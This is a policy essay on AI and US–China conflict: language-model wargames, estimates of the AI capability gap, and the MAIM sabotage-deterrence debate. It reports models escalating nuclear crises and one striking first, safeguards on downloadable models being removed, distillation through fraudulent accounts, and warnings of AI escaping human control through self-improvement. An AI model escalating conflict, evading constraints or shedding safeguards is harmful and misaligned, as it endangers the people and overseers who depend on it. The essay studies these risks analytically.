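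The models rarely launched an all-out nuclear attack, but they showed little of the reluctance to use nuclear weapons that has restrained human leaders since 1945. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. No model ever gave in or withdrew, even under acute pressure, and at most they reduced the level of violence. Conflict escalated faster when both sides had a record of doing what they said they would. Payne also found that one model was willing to strike first when it judged itself vulnerable, the behaviour Schelling and Ellsberg had feared in human governments.

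Some of these results may come from the design of the games. Every game had a winner, so a model that compromised could lose, whereas two real governments can both gain by avoiding a war. The models' memory of earlier turns faded, except when a rival had gone far beyond its stated intentions. Payne included this exception because people remember betrayals vividly, but it also gave the models more reason to distrust each other. Each result also rests on few games, since Claude and GPT-5.2 played each other only three times with a deadline and three times without.

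Payne reads the games as support for several theories about conflict, including Schelling's ideas about commitment and Jervis's about misperception. The games are weaker evidence than they seem, because the models' training text probably includes these theories and many discussions of them. A model that behaves as Schelling predicted may be reproducing that text. Payne himself argues that simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against how people are known to reason.

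In an earlier study, from 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same US–China crisis scenario. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the scenario was worded, and failed to take proper account of differences between opponents. This last weakness would matter most to a government trying to tell whether a particular rival is frightened or aggressive. The models in both studies are now old, and Payne's three differed so much that it is risky to assume newer ones would behave like any of them.

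### Whether a model would ever decide

One objection to these simulations is that no state would let a language model decide whether to go to war. Nuclear powers have strong reasons to leave that decision to humans, and a real leader would have advisers, generals and allies who could object to a model's recommendation. A simulation that gives models all the power therefore exaggerates the danger from their aggressiveness.

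But a model can influence a decision without making it. In the ship incident, one person asked the question, another ordered the aircraft into the air, and people called off the boarding. The chatbot supplied only a false fact, but that was enough to start the operation. Similarly, the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in the sensors, intelligence systems and conventional forces around nuclear command could give leaders false confidence in what they are told. A rule that only a human may order a launch would not protect against this, because the human would be relying on the same information.

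States might gain some advantage by giving up control. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because leaders have less opportunity to back down. Schelling had long argued that a side can strengthen a threat by limiting its own choices. However, the experiments were surveys, so they measured how people respond to the idea of an automated threat. A government would also have to consider what would happen if the system mistook an exercise for an attack.

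## What the United States and China know of each other's AI

A rival's AI is harder to measure than its missiles or uranium. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that AI "escapes easy counting". They warn that two governments may disagree about which is stronger, and that both might then go to war expecting to win. The United States and China can each see a good deal of the other's AI industry, but they cannot reliably judge from it what the other's best systems can do.

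### What an outsider can see

The United States and China can each gauge the other's AI from several kinds of evidence, all of which can mislead. Satellites can photograph data centres and their power lines, and trade records and company accounts give a rough count of chips. Researchers publish papers, companies advertise jobs, and people can test a model once its developer releases it.

| Sign | What it suggests | Why it predicts capability poorly |
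|---|---|---|
| Chips | How much computing a country can do | Counts miss smuggled chips and chips rented abroad |
| Data centres and power use | How fast an industry is growing | The same building can train a new model or serve customers |
| Released models | What those models can do | A company may have better ones that it has not released |
| Papers | Which methods researchers are using | Companies can keep their most valuable methods secret |
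| Hiring | What a company is working on | Recruitment does not show whether the work succeeded |

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example of a false positive, in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. American intelligence might also make the opposite error, counting the chips correctly but missing a new model design that makes far better use of them. Such a design can fit in a few files, which satellites can't detect.

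Outsiders also find it hard to tell how far a rival's military has adopted AI, even when officials discuss it in public. In 2026 the Pentagon banned Anthropic's products after a dispute over how the military could use them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, the US Air Force told contractors in July to remove the company's software by 1 September, but within a month said they could wait. Meanwhile the National Security Agency was using Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at hacking, and officials were testing whether it could break into protected foreign networks. A Chinese analyst who assumed the ban had ended the military's use of Anthropic's products would have underestimated the US government's AI capabilities.

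Each country has its own advantages in watching the other. Leading Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so Americans can run and examine those models on their own computers. The best American models are closed, and outsiders can only send them questions. But according to AI Frontiers, security at American laboratories is shockingly lax, and Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate. China may therefore learn more through spying.

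### The surprise of DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights for anyone to use, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American reasoning models, and a week later the share price of Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, fell by 17% in a day.

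Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by DeepSeek's R1, as did many leading American developers, according to an article in The Cipher Brief that AI Frontiers quotes. The article inferred that US intelligence agencies had not watched DeepSeek closely enough to give a warning. This is plausible but hard to check, because the agencies' reports are secret and officials sometimes overlook warnings they have received. Much of the evidence that DeepSeek was close behind was public. The company had released V3, the model on which it built R1, in December 2024, so anyone who tested V3 carefully had several weeks' notice.

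Many people were most struck by news reports that DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6 million, while American companies were spending billions on AI. The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time for the final training run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get about $5.6 million. That left out earlier research and failed experiments, salaries, and the price of buying the chips. It also left out the further training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at about $294,000. Comparing the cost of one training run with a rival's whole budget was misleading, much like the faulty comparison behind the missile gap.

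R1 was still remarkably efficient. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Grok 3, which the American company xAI introduced a month later, took nearly 90 times as many, yet the two models score almost the same on Epoch's capabilities index (139.3 for R1 and 138.7 for Grok 3). The scores are probably close partly because DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason at length, whereas Epoch scored a version of Grok 3 that answered directly. An intelligence agency that knew exactly how much computing each company had used would have expected Grok 3 to be far ahead.

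Chips still matter. By Epoch AI's measure, American companies made every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Computing power helps explain which country leads over several years, but it is a poor guide to how good the next model will be.

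### Estimates of the gap in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the US government's main tester of AI models. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI treats AI models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the test results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14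 times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI then converts the score into a lag in months by finding when American models first reached the same level. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applied the same method to a newer Chinese model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. Overall, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December, but in hacking it matched one from February.

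Britain's AI Security Institute also tests hacking ability. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that two leading Chinese models were four or five months behind, whereas in 2025 the institute had found open-weight models six to ten months behind. It cautioned that these results do not show whether such models will match the latest American advances as quickly.

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months. The four-month figure compares two ways of releasing models, and some open models are American, but journalists could easily mistake it for a newer estimate of China's position.

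| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with US models, five subjects | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own tests, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with US models | About 2 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models, hacking only | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4–5 months |
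| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese with best US models | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Open-weight with closed models | 4 months on average |

American officials commonly say the United States leads China in AI by roughly six months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That figure is a rule of thumb, but it is close to the results of the independent tests. American experts estimate that China is several years behind in making advanced chips, so the size of the lead also depends on which part of the industry an official has in mind.

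Measuring the gap in months can mislead, because the result depends on how fast American models are improving. If they improve by 50 points a month on CAISI's scale, a Chinese model that is 400 points behind is eight months behind. If American progress speeds up to 100 points a month, the same 400 points amount to only four months, and China seems to be catching up although its disadvantage is as large as before. The blogger thezvi made a similar point in *On Kimi K3*, writing that the gap had fallen to fewer months but that "the months are denser now".

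Percentages can make the gap even harder to see. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. When a test is easy, all good models score close to 100% and the difference between them almost disappears. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 both scored 96% on one set of advanced school mathematics problems, but when CAISI had them rewrite programs in a different programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%.

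### The second surprise, Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had reset the AI race overnight. The consultancy RANE (2026) noted that K3 ranked third in the world on an index of nine tests, slightly behind the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot's own results on 35 benchmarks put K3 level with American models one to seven weeks old. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 doubted that these results could be taken at face value.

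A week after the release, the British and American testing institutes published a joint study of K3's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps to complete, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models got past step 28. In another test, the models tried to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases and K3 in none. The institutes called their results preliminary, and K3's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark. K3 was nearly level with American models at some kinds of work and well behind at others, so a single figure cannot describe the gap.

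Opinion soon shifted again. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model trained specifically to find software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, by Z.ai's figures, it beat the leading public American models on one hacking benchmark and came just behind them on another. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party said the United States could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in critical areas, especially hacking. Their main example was an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A five-month lag is not very different from six, so the example is stronger evidence for the committees' other concern, that anyone can download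 the Chinese model and remove its safeguards.

### Distillation, rented chips and chosen benchmarks

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). The House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the committees also cite federal investigations.

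How much distillation distorts estimates of the gap depends on what a government wants to know. A Chinese model that learned to write software from Claude can still write software, so an estimate of what China could do with it today should count that skill. But if American companies block distillation, Chinese progress may slow, and an estimate based on distilled models will have overstated how well Chinese laboratories can advance alone. Distillation may also copy some skills better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. That would make sense if safeguards had kept American models from demonstrating attacks, since K3 could not have learned from answers those models did not give.

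Chinese companies have rented American chips in foreign data centres, so a count of the chips inside China misses part of their computing power. If a company used twice as many chips as American analysts knew about, its methods would look twice as efficient as they were. Smuggling has the same effect. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, alleges that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military.

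On 19 November 2026, a new US rule began to require licences for foreign data centres that use advanced American chips to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A week later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Estimates from the summer could therefore soon overstate China's AI capabilities, and officials who remember the shock of K3 might be slow to notice.

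Developers can also choose the tests that suit them. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 looked about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI put V4 eight months behind, partly because it used unpublished tests, so developers could not have trained their models on the answers. It also chose its tests before it saw the results. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of two recent Claude models, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than an older Claude on a private software test. Test procedure also affects scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower unless CAISI worded the questions as Z.ai advised.

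CAISI also has a stake in the results, since it belongs to a government that wants American AI to win. When it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced through NIST, CAISI's parent agency, that "American AI dominates". His statement shows that a careful estimate can be reduced to a slogan before it reaches the public. It does not show that the tests were biased, and CAISI has published its method in enough detail for others to criticise.

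### Models that laboratories keep to themselves

All these estimates compare models that testers could access. Companies usually have stronger ones that they are still training, checking for dangers or keeping for their own use. CAISI's July assessment shows how much this can matter, because the agency had access to Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available. On the test of turning software flaws into attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, the best publicly available American model in the comparison scored 41%, and Mythos Preview scored 57%. An analyst limited to public models would have seen a gap of about 20 points when the real one was at least 36. The world ranking that placed K3 third also left out Mythos.

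Another example came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal version of Claude had found the results, according to the news site The Record. One paper described a new attack on certain lattice problems, which did not break the main US standards, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. Until Anthropic published, nobody outside the company could have known from its public models that it had a system capable of this research. Outsiders cannot tell from the papers how far ahead of the public models the internal one was, since a weaker model might have found some of the same results with enough time and expert help.

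Chinese companies hold models back too. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety checks with selected partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The real gap between the two countries therefore depends on how long each side waits to release its models. Suppose the best public Chinese model is six months behind the best public American one. If American laboratories' private models are four months ahead of their public ones, and Chinese laboratories' are one month ahead, the private gap is nine months. If those two lead times were reversed, the private gap would be three months.

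The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. This would protect Chinese technology, but it would also end the close inspection that American estimates depend on for their accuracy. American officials would then have to rely more on spies and on evidence about chips and data centres, as they relied on spies and indirect evidence about Soviet missiles before they had satellites.

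China faces the same difficulty with American laboratories, since it cannot download their best models. Its officials seem to believe they are behind. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, told the *New York Times* that they recognise a gap that may favour the United States. A government that believes it is behind but doesn't know by how much has reason to fear that the gap is very large. A proposal to deter AI projects by threatening to sabotage them would make guesses about the gap much more dangerous.

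### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

Chinese government plans mostly focus on putting AI to use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI Plus" plan with a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Chan acknowledged in his testimony to Congress that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but said that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about efficiency, adoption and using AI in the physical world.

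It is less clear whether China prefers this course or has no alternative. Chan attributes it partly to government priorities and partly to a shortage of computing power and money, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives a similar explanation. A country that cannot get enough chips to train the largest models will concentrate on efficient ones whatever its leaders want. If Chinese factories learn to make better chips, China's leaders might start a race they now appear to reject.

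Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, argues that Washington underrates China's interest in AGI. In his account, under the Communist Party's "new national system", the state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards, and companies such as Alibaba turn the results into products. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Johnson concludes that the party-state now regards AGI as attainable and necessary.

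Wu's words are good evidence of what Alibaba wants, or wants investors to believe, but weaker evidence about Xi Jinping's government. An American executive's prediction of superintelligence, likewise, would not prove that the White House had a programme to build it. The spending on computing centres and research fits Johnson's theory, but a government that only wanted AI in every factory would spend money on them too.

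Others think Washington exaggerates the race. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China is not obviously acting as if it meant to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors benefit from the story. The Wire China describes how American AI companies invoke competition with China when they ask for more power plants, access to copyrighted data and an end to state regulation. The US air force similarly stood to benefit from claims of a missile gap.

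The industry's claims may be true even if it has a motive to exaggerate, and it was not the only source of the fear. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration imposed its sweeping controls on chip exports in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Officials and policy researchers did much of the work on the controls, including Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. The administration grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release.

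The two sides of this debate are partly describing different errors, and Washington could make both by being too relaxed about what Chinese companies can do and too alarmed about what the Chinese government intends. R1 and K3 showed that Americans can underrate Chinese capabilities, but they are not evidence that Chinese leaders seek superintelligence, since a country that wants cheap AI for its factories also benefits from excellent models. Public evidence suggests that China wants to be a leading AI power and has put wide adoption first. Nobody outside its leadership can say with confidence what it would do if superintelligence seemed close.

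### What China sees in the United States

American aims are confusing in a different way, because so many people state them in public. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. But his administration let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced either. A Chinese analyst could argue that Washington is seeking dominance, based on the public statements, or that it mostly wants revenue, based on the chip sales.

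Some Chinese commentators see American warnings about Chinese AI as a pretext. In Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), an editor introduced a translated American think-tank report on the dangers of Chinese AI. He told readers that its talk of various security threats ultimately served to lobby the American government to suppress China. He also thought that cheap Chinese models upset American hawks because they weaken a technological monopoly that the United States can use as a weapon. This is commentary on a business website, not a government statement, but the security dilemma would predict such suspicion, since the editor sees chip controls that Americans describe as protection against a dangerous rival as an attempt to hold China down.

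Chinese writers also discuss dangers that both countries share. An essay by CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reported that experts on both sides have similar worries about where AI is heading, and that some risks are too large for any country to handle alone. A more authoritative essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, appeared in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

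The essay is evidence that people close to the party leadership take very powerful AI seriously, which some Americans had doubted. It does not show what they would do about it. Leaders who believe an intelligence explosion is possible have a reason to slow down, but also a reason to fear that a rival will achieve one first. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could persuade China that it has to race rather than slow down.

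## The proposal to sabotage a rival's AI project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. Under their scheme, a government could attack a rival because of its estimate of how advanced the rival's AI is, although the United States and China can make such estimates only roughly.

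### The argument for MAIM

The argument starts from the belief that sole control of superintelligence would give a state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead too great for any rival or group of rivals to resist. Such a state could invent weapons faster than others could respond, and might find a way to disable their nuclear forces. Hendrycks and colleagues compared this advantage to that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs. If the state lost control of its AI, its rivals would still be in danger, so they have reason to stop the project either way.

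The route they consider most dangerous is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and design their own successors. A lead of a few months could then grow very large, because the leader's research would accelerate before its rivals' did. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. This is a commitment problem like the one German leaders saw in Russia's growth before 1914.

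The argument also assumes that sabotage is fairly easy. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Rivals would first spy on the project and then secretly interfere with it, for example by degrading a training run. If that failed, they could turn to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the developer a chance to stop before the next.

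Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM partly as a description of what states will do anyway. They wrote in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that a nation on the verge of superintelligence would be a national security emergency for its rivals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, agrees that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default. But in *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked why states had gone no further than export controls if they already had these motives. Perhaps no project has yet looked dangerous enough, in which case the theory remains untested.

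Even if the threat of sabotage arises on its own, Hendrycks and colleagues think states must work to keep it from escalating. They want governments to tell each other which projects they would consider intolerable and how they would respond. Data centres should be built in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections, and later AI systems that help verify compliance, should let a rival tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service. States should also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that only a major attack could disrupt them.

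This last recommendation is unusual because it asks a government to leave some of its most valuable property exposed. This keeps the early steps, which are the least dangerous, available to a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer deterrence to a race, but they warn that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks infeasible. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

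### Why the scheme depends on seeing the rival's progress

A state can carry out the threat at the right moment only if it knows how far its rival has got. In August 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers, whose editor-in-chief is Hendrycks, that the MAIM proposal underestimated this difficulty. He first objected that it relied too heavily on monitoring chips, computing power and data centres, which are poor guides to what a rival's best models can do. He wanted intelligence agencies to watch algorithms, model designs, methods of learning from less data, talent and energy as well.

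Even an agency that watched all of these might be too slow. A laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before its rivals understood what had happened. Each government would know this was possible, so it might feel pressed to decide immediately on a vague sign of progress. Arnold described a spiral much like Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in which each side expects its rival to attack if the rival suspects a breakthrough, and therefore considers attacking first.

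AI development is also spread out. Arnold counted at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some with several sites, and more in allied European countries. Hendrycks and colleagues expected AI-assisted verification to help once development became less centralised, but Arnold objected that the tools for this did not yet exist and might arrive too late.

Spying may itself provoke the rival. An agent who can report how good a model is may also be able to steal it, and the rival cannot easily tell which the agent came to do. During the Cold War, each superpower tolerated some of the other's espionage, but botched missions still caused crises. A state under threat of sabotage also has reason to make its AI look weaker than it is, unlike Khrushchev, who exaggerated his missile force to frighten the Americans. The state's rival would know about this incentive and might distrust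 even an honest report of slow progress.

### A false alarm and a missed breakthrough

Arnold's example of a false positive shows how such an error could escalate. China stockpiles chips for a cloud computing service, and the United States fears a surge towards superintelligence. Suppose American leaders think they would lose 100 units of value from Chinese dominance and 10 from a campaign of sabotage, including the harm from any retaliation. If sabotage always worked, it would be worth attempting whenever the chance of a real Chinese bid for superintelligence exceeded 10%. If it worked only half the time, the threshold would rise to 20%.

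Suppose the Americans initially put the chance of a bid at 5%. They believe China would certainly stockpile chips if it were making a bid, and that there is a one in five chance it would stockpile them for other reasons if it were not. After seeing the stockpile, they should put the chance of a bid at 21%. That is just enough to justify sabotage, although almost four in five such attacks would hit a harmless project.

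China would know it had been building a cloud service, so it would probably see the sabotage as aggression rather than as a warning about superintelligence. It might retaliate, move its chips to protected sites and keep foreigners away. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state hardens its project and rejects transparency despite several rounds of escalation, its rivals will have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. But an innocent state might do the same after repeated attacks. American analysts made a similar mistake when they treated Iraq's denials as further evidence of a weapons programme.

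In Arnold's false negative, the United States misses a more efficient Chinese model design and does nothing while secret sabotage might still work. Arnold feared that China would then gain superintelligence and dominance. American leaders might instead discover the project shortly before it succeeded, too late for gradual pressure. They would then have to accept the result or order a large attack at once. But a government that acted on weaker evidence to avoid missing such a project would attack more cloud services by mistake.

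### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation for an attack that sensors can usually detect, but under MAIM, states would punish a rival's progress towards a capability that nobody can measure well. Wildeford and Delaney compare the two in detail in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | AI progress beyond an unclear limit |
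| Warning | Sensors can detect missiles in flight | A project may be hidden, or its importance unclear |
| Culprit | Usually obvious | A saboteur may imitate another country |
| Effect of the response | Almost certain devastation | Uncertain, since developers can rebuild or move |
| Loss of control | Warheads do not launch themselves | Advanced AI might escape its makers |

A false suspicion about a rival's AI laboratory could last for years, and each new data centre might seem to confirm it. By contrast, a false report of missiles in flight, like the one Soviet officers received in September 1983, is obviously false within half an hour, when nothing lands.

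Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the research organisation RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the Cold War logic of the first strike. Peace during the Cold War, he writes, depended on neither side being able to disarm the other, so both could safely wait. In his view, MAIM instead requires each side to stay vulnerable and be ready to attack before the other succeeds. In an earlier essay that he quotes, Mazarr, Karl Mueller and Iskander Rehman warned that each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

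They also doubted that the threat was credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and neither would have intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war. Even a cyberattack could be risky. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

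Sabotage may also achieve too little. MIRI points out that Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's enrichment centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Developers whose training run went wrong could return to an earlier saved version of the model. Abecassis took part in tabletop exercises in which the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and he never saw this halt AI development, though he admits the sample was small. A state that expects only a delay might decide that the prize is worth the delay. Its rival would then have to threaten something more valuable than the project, which would make a wider war more likely.

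### The authors' replies

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered the critics in September 2025. They accepted that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but said that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. They argued that agreed steps and inspections would make an existing danger more manageable.

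This is a fair answer to critics who compare MAIM with a world in which nobody fears superintelligence, but it is less convincing on the risk of false alarms. During the missile gap, Americans greatly overestimated Soviet forces, but they responded by building weapons of their own. A government that had publicly promised to sabotage any dangerous project would find it harder to respond to a similar overestimate without attacking.

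Hendrycks and Khoja also think that critics make too much of the comparison with nuclear weapons, because MAIM works by stopping a project and does not require the saboteur to survive a first strike or the victim to know who was responsible. An anonymous attack can indeed disrupt a training run, but the victim may blame the wrong country and retaliate against it. This is a real possibility if, as several of these writers suggest, Russia has more reason than China to resort to sabotage because it is further behind in AI.

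Hendrycks and Khoja call the sabotage preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The original paper more accurately called it preventive. They regard the pursuit of total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence. This argument holds only if the saboteur has correctly judged what its rival is doing.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting the limit at a fully autonomous recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation. Abecassis had warned that rivals might have only days or weeks to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. Suppose a rival needs three months to notice a recursion and another two to disrupt it. The rival can act in time if the recursion takes six months to produce superintelligence, but not if it takes four. Nobody has seen a full recursion, so these timings are guesses.

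It is also unclear when a recursion begins. According to MIRI, AI will speed up its developers' research gradually, so a state could advance in small steps without ever giving its rival an obvious reason to act. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible already, because AI agents now do so much of the programming at AI laboratories.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise limit. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, so only the response is uncertain in that example. With AI, a government may also be unsure whether anything has happened.

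### Which premises hold

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is. For simplicity, it assumes that the United States leads in AI and China is the possible saboteur.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
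| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM correctly describes what will happen. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. The estimates are one analyst's judgments, but they show how several claims can each be fairly plausible and still be unlikely to all be true.

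The first claim is about what China expects, so it could be true even if China is mistaken. China might fear American dominance even if its own nuclear weapons would survive, and Delaney thinks that superintelligence would struggle to disable all of them. China could also underestimate the threat. Many influential people there doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, and they might not react until the United States had succeeded. In Delaney's middle case, the transition would take months to years, slow enough for China to notice but fast enough for the United States to pull far ahead.

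On the second claim, he weighs China's distrust of American promises against its fear of retaliation. China might also hold back if it thought it could steal or copy the American model soon afterwards. The third claim depends partly on whether China offers to slow down too. The United States would be more likely to accept a slowdown if China did, and more likely to fight if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own.

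Delaney separates this forecast from the question of whether governments should want MAIM. Someone who thinks AI developers need many more years to make superintelligence safe may accept some risk of conflict to slow them down, but someone more worried about nuclear war may not. Supporters of MAIM would advise a government to leave its data centres exposed to foreign spies and cyberattacks, while opponents would advise it to harden them, spread training across many sites and threaten severe retaliation.

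### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr rejects the assumption that one state will suddenly pull ahead of the rest. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. AI discoveries would still take time to test and manufacture, so neither side would face a single moment when it had to attack or submit. He thinks the more likely danger is a series of smaller emergencies, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen.

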